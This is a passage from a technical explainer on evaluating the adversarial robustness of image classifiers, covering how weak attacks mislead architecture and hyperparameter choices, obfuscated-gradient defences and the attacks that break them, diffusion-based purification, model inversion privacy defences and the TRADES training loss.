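This agreement of 0.998 is less impressive than it looks, because a developer could have ranked these architectures almost as well without any attack. Accuracy on unaltered images had a rank correlation of 0.985 with accuracy under PGD-20, and local search guided by the former reached 47.8%. In this benchmark, an architecture that learns well tends to do well on every test, so there was little room for FGSM to produce a wrong ranking.

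Wu and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the architectures at 8/255, but their table of correlations covers only unaltered images, FGSM and PGD. The nearest published evidence is their check for gradient obfuscation, in which they grouped the architectures by how many of the six connections carry no signal, took the most robust one from each of five groups, and ran the gradient-free Square Attack on it at 3/255. For four of the five architectures, accuracy under Square Attack was within 0.1 points of accuracy under PGD. For the fifth, which had the most empty connections, it was 1 point lower. Both attacks ranked the five in the same order. This makes a hidden reversal of the ranking under AutoAttack less likely, but five architectures are a small sample of 6,466.

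The benchmark also fixes the training method, so every network learned from PGD-7 examples with the same loss function, learning rate and batch size. Developers change these things when they tune a defence, and the changes can affect the gap much more than the architecture does. For example, Gowal and colleagues' MART network had a gap of more than 10 points between PGD-20 and their final suite.

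### The same architectures without adversarial training

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) had already tested the same 6,466 architectures after ordinary training in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. Wu and colleagues report that the rank correlation between FGSM and PGD at 8/255 was only 0.487 in those networks.

The correlation may be low because the networks' scores barely differed. Without adversarial training, networks usually lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD at this budget. If most of them score close to zero, their order depends on a handful of images, and the low correlation is weak evidence about which network a developer should choose.

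A smaller budget makes it possible to test this explanation. Jung and colleagues also attacked the networks at ε = 1/255, where the best ones kept more than half their accuracy even under APGD. They ran local search guided by FGSM, and again guided by accuracy on unaltered images, and averaged the results over 100 runs:

| Test on CIFAR-10, ε = 1/255 | Best architecture for that test | Search guided by FGSM | Search guided by unaltered images |
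|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.24% | 69.10% | 63.95% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 58.85% | 48.27% | 41.17% |
| APGD-CE, 100 steps | 54.02% | 23.18% | 18.74% |
| Square Attack | 73.61% | 69.47% | 69.59% |

The search ended within 0.14 points of the highest FGSM accuracy, but the selection loss was 10.6 points under PGD and 30.8 points under APGD-CE. Accuracies near zero therefore can't be the whole explanation.

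The inequality shows that the gap between FGSM and APGD-CE accuracy must have varied widely between architectures. It averaged 45.9 points for the architectures that the search chose. The best architecture under APGD-CE scored 54.02%, and no architecture scored above 69.24% under FGSM, so the gap for that architecture was at most 15.2 points.

Guiding the search with FGSM still worked better than guiding it with unaltered images. The gain was 7.1 points under PGD, or 40% of the improvement available, and 4.4 points under APGD-CE, or 13%.

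Some of the difference between PGD and APGD-CE may come from how Jung and colleagues set up PGD. They describe it as pushing each image towards the class the network considered least likely, which is harder than causing just any error. Their PGD may therefore have been a fairly weak attack despite its 40 steps.

FGSM is exact on a linear model, so its failures reflect how much the loss curves within the perturbation budget. Training against PGD lowers the loss at points throughout the budget and probably leaves the networks with similar, mild curvature, which would make the gap between the two attacks more even across architectures. Ordinary training doesn't limit curvature in this way, so the loss may curve far more in some architectures than in others.

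Another measurement by Jung and colleagues fits this explanation. They computed the norm of each network's Jacobian matrix, which describes how strongly the outputs respond to tiny changes in the input. Like FGSM, the norm depends only on the slope at the original image. It ranked the networks much as FGSM did, and at small budgets much as the other attacks did. At larger budgets its ranking no longer matched those of the other attacks, especially APGD, which can follow the curve of the loss away from the starting point.

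The rankings from multi-step attacks were also unstable in ordinary networks. When Jung and colleagues compared the same architectures across datasets, the FGSM rankings were positively correlated, but the correlations for the other attacks were close to zero or negative. An architecture that withstood PGD on CIFAR-10 was no more likely than others to withstand it on CIFAR-100. So the 54.02% that FGSM missed may be partly due to chance in one training run, and a developer who found it with a strong attack might not have been able to reproduce it elsewhere. In adversarially trained networks, however, Wu and colleagues found that robust accuracy ranked the architectures similarly on all three datasets.

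*A3D* (2022), which describes a platform for finding robust architectures and effective attacks, reports a smaller loss in accuracy. Random search guided by FGSM found an architecture with 41.6% accuracy under a stronger attack that the platform had put together. Random search guided by the stronger attack found one with 49.4%, which is 7.8 points higher. Part of that difference may be luck, because the result of a random search depends on which architectures it happens to draw.

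### Comparing different kinds of model

The candidates in these searches are very similar, and the gap can vary more among models that are less alike. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 published ImageNet models on nine qualities, including adversarial robustness. They measured robustness by taking the geometric mean of a model's accuracies under FGSM and PGD and dividing it by the model's accuracy on unaltered images. They then repeated the comparison with AutoAttack.

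The main conclusions about training methods and architectures were mostly the same under both protocols, but the order of the models changed, with a rank correlation of 0.64. When Hesse and colleagues combined all nine qualities into one score, the five best models under the AutoAttack version were all adversarially trained.

Scores near zero explain much of this. AutoAttack reduced nearly all the models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, and the average robustness score fell from 0.20 to 0.04. Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD as their main test partly because AutoAttack left few differences to study among ordinary models. That reason makes sense for describing a broad collection of models, but it is a poor reason for choosing a defence with the weaker test.

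The A1 training recipe, which trains ordinary supervised networks for 600 epochs without generating adversarial examples, shows the risk. In a comparison of 19 models, A1 raised the average FGSM-and-PGD score from 0.12 to 0.47. In a separate comparison of 11 models, adversarial training raised it from 0.12 to 0.52. Although these scores are similar, the A1 models scored 0.05 under AutoAttack, while the adversarially trained models scored 0.68.

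Self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, gave a milder version of the same result. Models fully retrained on ImageNet afterwards scored 0.24 under FGSM and PGD, compared with 0.16 for ordinary supervised models, but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack.

The adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD. A stronger attack with the same budget shouldn't produce higher scores, so the two protocols probably differ in budget or scale, and subtracting one score from the other would not give a proper gap. The comparison between A1 and adversarial training doesn't depend on the protocols matching, because both groups faced the same two tests.

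### Tuning with a cheaper attack inside training

A developer usually tunes settings such as the learning rate. In adversarial training, most of the computation goes into generating the training examples. Mendes and colleagues tried to reduce this by training candidates against attacks that take less computation.

The study covers 19,208 configurations and took about 50,000 GPU hours. It uses three network-dataset pairs: a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Training had an ordinary phase and an adversarial phase, though some configurations skipped one of them. The hyperparameters were the learning rate, momentum and batch size for each phase, the step size of PGD, the share of training spent on the adversarial phase, and the share of attacked images in each batch.

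Mendes and colleagues compared the errors of models trained with FGSM, PGD-5 and PGD-10 with those of models trained with PGD-20. On ImageNet, all the correlations were above 95%. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the correlations for PGD-5 and PGD-10 stayed above 80% and were usually above 90%. The correlations for FGSM were above 90% on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN they reached only about 70% at ε = 4/255 and fell as low as 53% at ε = 8/255.

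In this study, $W(h)$ and $S(h)$ belong to two different models that share the same settings. The inequality still holds, because it is only arithmetic on two scores, but the gap now includes any effect of the training attack on the finished model. The gap can also be negative. Training with FGSM can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks. Mendes and colleagues suggest this as a reason for FGSM's lower correlations. If a setting causes this collapse when training with FGSM but works well when training with PGD-20, a developer who tests the FGSM-trained model with a multi-step attack will wrongly discard that setting.

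Weaker attacks saved a moderate amount of training time. For the ImageNet network, replacing PGD-20 with FGSM cut training time by a median of 54%, replacing it with PGD-5 cut it by 42%, and with PGD-10 by 28%. To use these savings, Mendes and colleagues extended an optimiser called taKG, which tests some candidates in faster training runs, builds a statistical model of how those results relate to results from slower runs, and uses the model to decide what to try next. The original version saved time by training for fewer epochs. Letting it also vary the number of PGD steps made tuning 2.1 times faster on SVHN and 1.28 times faster on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the extended version reached the same quality in 22 hours instead of 32.

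The largest speed-up came on SVHN at ε = 8/255, even though FGSM scores predicted PGD-20 results worst there. An optimiser like taKG can learn how far to rely on each attack while still searching for the best result with PGD-20. A developer who simply sorts the candidates by their FGSM scores has no such protection. The target in these runs also gave half its weight to errors on unaltered images, which reduced the effect of any mistake about robustness.

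These results don't show that the chosen settings would hold up under AutoAttack. PGD-20 was the strongest attack in the study, and it relies on the same gradients as PGD-5 and PGD-10. If a setting makes those gradients useless for finding adversarial examples, all three attacks can make the model look more robust than it is. The evidence supports using fewer PGD steps during tuning when PGD-20 is a good enough test of the final model, which a developer has to establish separately.

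### Attacks that favour opposite settings

Weak and strong attacks usually differ in how thoroughly they search. But when two attacks differ in kind, the setting that defends better against one may defend worse against the other. Zimmer and Karame (2025) found this with transfer and query-based attacks in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and changed one hyperparameter at a time. For the transfer attack, they made adversarial examples on ten substitute models of various architectures. For the query-based attack, they ran Square Attack with only 500 queries per image. Both had a budget of 8/255. These are some of the results for a single network, averaged over three training runs:

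| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

A developer who tuned the learning rate against the query-based attack would choose 0.08 and lose 49 points against the transfer attack. One who tuned against the transfer attack would choose 0.0002 and lose 14 points against the query-based attack. The query-based attack does more damage at 0.0002 and the transfer attack does more at 0.08, so neither is the weaker attack at both settings.

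Zimmer and Karame attribute the conflict to smoothness, meaning how little the loss curves as the input changes. The large steps of a high learning rate tend to move a network out of narrow valleys in the loss and into wide ones, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Networks in wide valleys also tend to respond more smoothly to changes in the input. Zimmer and Karame checked this on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rose as the learning rate fell.

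A smooth network is harder to attack through queries because the attacker needs a larger change. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed to cause an error, $G$ the length of the loss gradient at the original image, and $\sigma$ the largest curvature there. Zimmer and Karame use an earlier result that bounds the size of the smallest successful change δ from below:

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{G} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{G^3}$$

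When $c = 1$ and $G = 2$, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.4 if the curvature is 0.4, and at least 0.25 if the curvature is 1. In the second case a change of 0.25 might work, though the bound doesn't prove that it will.

In a transfer attack, an adversarial example made on a substitute works on the target if the target's loss rises in roughly the same direction. The substitutes were trained with default settings and were fairly smooth, so their examples worked on smooth targets. At high learning rates, the median cosine similarity between the substitute and target gradients was about 0.25. As the learning rate fell, the similarity approached zero, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. A rough network may therefore have many weak spots close to each image that the substitutes don't reveal.

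The measured gradients support this explanation better than the accompanying proof does. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on the probability that an attack transfers, and argue that it falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in their formula, more curvature in the target raises the limit, all else being equal. Only lower similarity between the gradients reduces it, so their argument holds only if that similarity falls enough to outweigh the added curvature.

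The advantage of a low learning rate may also depend on the attacker not adapting. All ten substitutes were trained with default settings. An attacker who suspected a low learning rate could train substitutes the same way, and their gradients might match the target's more closely.

On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.002 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 21% but reduced it under the query-based attack from 34% to 23%. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 56%. Weight decay and batch size showed the same conflict between attacks, though less consistently. Lower weight decay and larger batches tended to help against the transfer attack, while the opposite changes tended to help against the query-based one. Lowering momentum tended to help slightly against both.

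The conflict largely disappeared when Zimmer and Karame tuned all four hyperparameters together and scored each configuration by the lower of its two robust accuracies. After 100 trials, a single network reached 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query-based attack, slightly better on both than the best results in the table. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 87%. An adversarially trained model scored 18 points higher under the transfer attack and 38 points higher under the query-based one.

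## How can a defence defeat gradient-based attacks without being robust?

PGD can only make progress if the gradient at its current input points towards higher loss. A defence can spoil that gradient and leave every adversarial example in place. Take the two-input classifier from the first section, with the score

$$s(x_1, x_2) = 1.2 - x_1 - 0.2\,x_2 + x_1 x_2$$

PGD fooled the classifier in three steps, ending at (1, −0.5) with a score of −0.20. Suppose the developer now rounds each coordinate to the nearest multiple of 0.5 before computing the score. Near (0, 0), small changes to the input no longer change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. Measured robust accuracy on this input goes from 0% to 100%. But rounding leaves (1, −0.5) unchanged, and the classifier still misclassifies it.

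In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner sorted such defences into three kinds by what happens to the gradient, and described a way to attack each kind. The gradient may be missing or incorrect, change at random, or vanish or explode during backpropagation through a long computation.

### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. The rounding step above is one example, and thermometer encoding, a real defence by Buckman and colleagues, is another. It turns each pixel value into a string of bits. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel leave the string unchanged.

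The correction is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the troublesome step with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. If the defence is a filter $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, and $g(x)$ is close to $x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

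In the rounding example, the attacker rounds the input and then uses the gradient of the original score at the rounded point. Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.5, this attack takes the same three steps that PGD took against the undefended classifier. Against thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass only. They found that using the ramp on the forward pass too made the attack many times less effective, presumably because the attack then searches for inputs that fool a different model.

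Buckman and colleagues had built their own attack for thermometer-encoded images, and both evaluations used a budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| CIFAR-10 model | Inventors' attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study. A developer who added thermometer encoding to an adversarially trained model because of the 80% figure would have lost 17 points of robust accuracy. The encoding probably did harm because it also weakened training. The model learned from examples generated by the inventors' attack, so it was never trained on the ones that attack missed.

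### Random gradients

Some defences change the input or the network at random each time they classify an image. Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels across, then placed it at a random position on a 331-pixel canvas. A gradient computed for one size and position may be of little use for the next.

Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, attacks the average. If $t$ is a random transformation, the attacker raises the expected loss, using

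$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big]$$

In practice, the attacker draws several transformations at each step and averages the gradients. Ten draws cut the random error by a factor of about three but take ten times the computation.

Xie and colleagues had attacked their defence using a small fixed set of sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to run such an attack and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times out of ten. Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, failed similarly. Its inventors had tested it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced accuracy to zero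 at ε = 0.031.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

To compute a gradient, a program works backwards through the network and multiplies in a factor for each layer. If the typical factor is 0.9, the product after 1,000 layers is about $10^{-46}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. If it is 1.1, the product is about $10^{41}$, which is too large to store in 32 bits. Few classifiers are that deep, but some defences run a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, and every iteration adds layers.

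Defense-GAN is one of these. It has a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. For each input, the defence searches for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, and classifies that image instead. The idea is that the generator only produces natural-looking images, so the adversarial pattern should disappear.

Reparameterisation lets the attacker avoid the long search. The attacker adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels and submits $G(z)$. A perfect search would return this image unchanged, so the attacker needs the gradient through only the generator and the classifier. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which means that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have no robustness. But the real search alters these images slightly, which was enough to stop the attack. They then attacked the real system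 with BPDA and succeeded on 45% of handwritten digits.

### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. One of the seven described a detector of adversarial examples that its inventors had not proposed as a defence. The new attacks completely broke six of the seven, leaving accuracies between 0% and 9%, and partially broke the other, Defense-GAN. All the attacks stayed within the original papers' threat models.

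The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the other was a variant by Na and colleagues. The variant kept 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, close to the accuracy its inventors had reported.

### Obscurity

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time and gave the problem a formula. For a model $m_\theta$ and the set $N_\epsilon(x)$ of permitted inputs around $x$, the true adversarial risk from the first section is

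$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell(m_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

and the surrogate risk under an attack $a$ is

$$\hat L(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(m_\theta(a(\theta, x, y)), y)\big]$$

The model's obscurity to the attack is the difference $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, a)$. It is high when the model has many adversarial examples that the attack misses. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, but any better attack gives a lower bound on it.

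If $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each risk is one minus an accuracy. The overestimation gap from the previous section is then

$$W - S = \big[L - \hat L(\text{weak})\big] - \big[L - \hat L(\text{strong})\big]$$

The gap is the model's obscurity to the weak attack minus its obscurity to the strong one. A gap of zero can therefore mean that neither attack misses anything, or that both miss the same amount. FGSM and PGD-1000 both fail against the rounding classifier, and the gap is zero.

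### Estimating a direction without gradients

To find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), the query-based attack mentioned in the first section. Let $J$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, which the attacker wants to push below zero. SPSA draws a random vector $v$ whose entries are all +1 or −1, evaluates $J$ a distance $\delta$ away in both directions, and estimates

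$$\hat d = \frac{J(x + \delta v) - J(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v$$

It averages this over many random vectors, moves the input in the direction that lowers $J$, and projects it back into the budget.

This works on the rounding classifier. Take the original input (0, 0) and δ = 0.5:

| $v$ | Score at $+\delta v$ | Score at $-\delta v$ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.85 | 2.05 | (−1.2, −1.2) |
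| (1, −1) | 0.55 | 1.35 | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| Average | | | (−1.0, −0.2) |

The average equals the classifier's gradient at (0, 0) before the developer added rounding. Rounding hides the slope from an attacker who looks at infinitely small changes, but not from one who compares points half a unit apart. With δ = 0.1, all four points would round to (0, 0) and the estimate would be zero, so the attacker has to choose δ carefully.

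With two inputs, four evaluations are enough. With thousands of pixels the estimates are much noisier, and SPSA needs orders of magnitude more computation than a gradient attack. Uesato and colleagues therefore used it only where gradients were unavailable or suspect, and these were their results:

| Defence | Dataset and ε (out of 255) | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack | New attack |
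|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | below 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | about 1% | averaged gradients |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | no large drop | SPSA |

PixelDefend adjusts each image to make it more probable under a model of natural images, and this long adjustment makes gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 9% using BPDA. BPDA and SPSA work so differently that their results are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, although SPSA was slow enough on this defence that a longer run might have found more adversarial examples.

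The guided denoiser is an ordinary network that cleans the image before classification, and its gradients are usable. It won a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defence. The "white-box" test in the original paper generated adversarial examples for the classifier alone and passed them through the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, and accuracy fell to zero. The earlier attack was weak because it targeted the wrong model, and more steps would not have helped.

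Adversarial training has no component that would obviously spoil gradients, but a network can learn to mask its gradients during training, so Uesato and colleagues tested it too. As the first section described, SPSA was slightly less effective than PGD against the adversarially trained model.

### Purification with diffusion models

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both try to replace an attacked image with a natural-looking one. The idea returned in 2022 with much better image generators. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean images for an ordinary classifier. Their defence, DiffPure, first mixes noise into the attacked image $x_a$:

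$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

Here η is Gaussian noise and α is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the developer adds more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise also removes the features that identify the object, so the developer has to choose a moderate amount.

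DiffPure is hard to attack for two of the reasons above. It draws new noise every time, and its hundreds of denoising steps each pass through a deep network, which adds up to thousands of layers. Storing all the intermediate results for a backward pass also takes too much memory, so Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with these gradients and 20 noise samples per step, compared with 65.24% for the best network of the same size adversarially trained without extra data.

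When Nie and colleagues removed the noise with a deterministic version of the same process, accuracy under attack dropped to 39.86%, although accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. They took this as evidence that randomness makes a better defence, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concluded that these models rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot remove adversarial perturbations.

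The first problem was that the attack on DiffPure used inaccurate gradients. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice it depends on a numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed gradients directly through a denoising process that removes the same amount of noise in far fewer steps, and left the defence itself unchanged. DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT fell from 74.38% with adjoint gradients to 46.84% with the new ones.

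These are the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, including later ones by Kassis and colleagues:

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | BPDA with EOT | identity in place of purifier | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | shortened process | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | shortened process | 46.84% |
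| Kassis and colleagues, one purification | AutoAttack | exact | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | AutoAttack | exact | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, worst of ten | AutoAttack | exact | 17.19% |

The evaluations used different samples of 256 or 512 images and not always the same classifier, so differences of a few points mean little.

BPDA, which had broken most of the filters of 2018, was the weakest attack here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the identity function is a good replacement for JPEG compression and blurring on the backward pass because they change a clean image very little. Diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, so the identity function is a poor replacement for them. AutoAttack also did worse than plain PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim note that it may not suit randomised defences, possibly because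 it adjusts its step size by checking whether the loss has improved, and here the loss also changes at random.

Lee and Kim's results also show what a weak attack can do to a choice of settings. GDMP, another purifier, can steer the denoising so that the result stays similar to the input. They tested it without this guidance and with two measures of similarity:

| Guidance | Unaltered images | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
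|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity (SSIM) | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The three settings score almost the same under BPDA. A developer who picked the highest score would choose mean squared error and lose 14 points against the stronger attack. A developer who treated the scores as tied and chose by accuracy on unaltered images would pick SSIM and lose 32 points. The guidance probably helps the attacker because it preserves the input, including the adversarial pattern.

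Another wrong choice was to combine purification with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues found that purifying images before they reached an adversarially trained classifier raised its accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim attacked with their own gradients and found that purification lowered accuracy, from 69.03% to 58.24% for one classifier.

### Exact gradients and repeated attempts

Kang, Song and Li (2023) instead sought the exact gradient in *DiffAttack*. To limit memory use, they saved only the intermediate images and recomputed the process one segment at a time during the backward pass. They also added a loss at intermediate steps so that the attack would not depend entirely on the loss at the end of the process. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was more than 20 points lower under their attack than under earlier ones. *ADBM* (2024) still judged the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient,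 and stressed that evaluators need enough attack steps and noise samples.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) then found errors in the earlier programs for computing exact gradients. Rounding in a common software library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Programs also left out the gradient that flows through guidance. With these errors corrected, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation. Lee and Kim had already measured 46.84% with approximate gradients, so the exact gradients mostly confirmed their result.

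Leaving guidance out of the gradient mattered far more for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient, and it reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and measured 25.78% by majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single wrong answer among the 128 counted as a successful attack.

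The measured robustness of a randomised defence depends on how repeated attempts are counted, as well as on how gradients are computed. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that testing one random purification understates the risk from an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly. Suppose an image fools the system one time in ten. A single test will usually record it as safe, but the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Kassis and colleagues' figure of 17.19% for DiffPure allows the attacker ten attempts. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues had instead counted an attack as successful only if the system erred in all ten trials. Part of the fall from 48.05% to 17.19% thus reflects a threat model more generous to the attacker, and a developer should choose one counting rule before comparing configurations.

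Once the gradients were correct, attacks designed for diffusion purifiers were barely stronger than the standard attack. With majority voting, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under both the standard attack and a corrected DiffAttack, and 38.28% under a corrected DiffHammer, a difference of three images out of 256.

Kassis and colleagues could reduce accuracy further only by changing the budget. Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, they limited the change in the whole image as measured by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. Their attack made smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the added noise does not hide well. This left DiffPure and GDMP with at most 3.13% accuracy, even with majority voting. These figures are for a different threat model, so they don't correct the earlier ones at 8/255. *TARO* (2026) also reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under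 this attack, and presents a new purifier that kept substantially more.

### The same mistake in privacy defences

Privacy researchers have run into the same problem with model inversion attacks, in which an attacker uses a trained face classifier to reconstruct what a person in its training data looks like. An image generator produces a face from a list of numbers, and the attacker uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the numbers until the classifier classifies the face as the target person. A separate recognition network then checks whether the reconstruction looks like that person, and the share of successes measures how much the classifier leaks. A better attack can only reveal more, so measured leakage is a lower bound, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

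Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers mostly tested defences with one fixed attack at its published settings. Smith and colleagues kept the generator and the trained classifiers the same and changed the attack in two simple ways, multiplying its learning rate by ten and replacing its loss with cross-entropy, either ordinary or with negative label smoothing.

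Negative label smoothing sets the target probability for the chosen person to about 1.05. The gradient with respect to that person's logit is the current probability minus the target, so it stays near −0.05 when the classifier is certain, whereas with ordinary cross-entropy it would shrink to zero. This loss came from a defence called NegLS, which trains classifiers with negative label smoothing and so suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows.

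On FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, a ResNet-152 leaked as follows:

| Defence | Standard attack | Strongest of the standard and two changed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| RoLSS-SSF | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |

Of the eight practical defences in the study, NegLS leaked least under the standard attack but ranked fifth under the changed attacks. A developer who chose it over TL-DMI would have had 23 points more leakage under the changed attacks. Trap-MID leaked more under these attacks than an undefended model did under the standard one.

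The network used to score the reconstructions also affects the results. When Smith and colleagues scored the same images with an adversarially trained network instead of an ordinary recognition network, measured leakage rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained target and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended target. They treat neither network as correct, so a developer comparing an adversarially trained model with an undefended one could reach opposite conclusions depending on which network did the scoring.

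An increase in leakage under a better attack doesn't by itself show that a defence was suppressing its gradients, because the standard attack was also poorly tuned for ordinary models. On CelebA, another face dataset, the changed attacks raised leakage from 45.9% to 69.5% for the undefended model, but only from 34.0% to 35.9% for NegLS.

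## Can hyperparameter tuning itself pick a falsely robust model?

Yes, ordinary adversarial training sometimes produces a network whose gradients mislead PGD, even if the developer hasn't added a filter or a random component. Such a network can score higher under PGD than a more robust one, so a developer who tunes against PGD will tend to choose it. The most detailed evidence concerns TRADES, a training method designed to let developers trade accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method.

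### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues' method trains the model to give the correct label to attacked images. TRADES trains it to give the correct label to unaltered images and to change its answer as little as possible under attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, and $p(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. The hyperparameter β sets the weight of this second term.

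Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on an unaltered image, and the first class is correct. An attack changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The cross-entropy on the unaltered image is 0.357, and the divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.097. The divergence makes up 21% of the total loss when β = 1 and 62% when β = 6.

The attack inside training is usually PGD-10, but it maximises the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It can't start at the original image, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the training program first adds a little random noise to the image.

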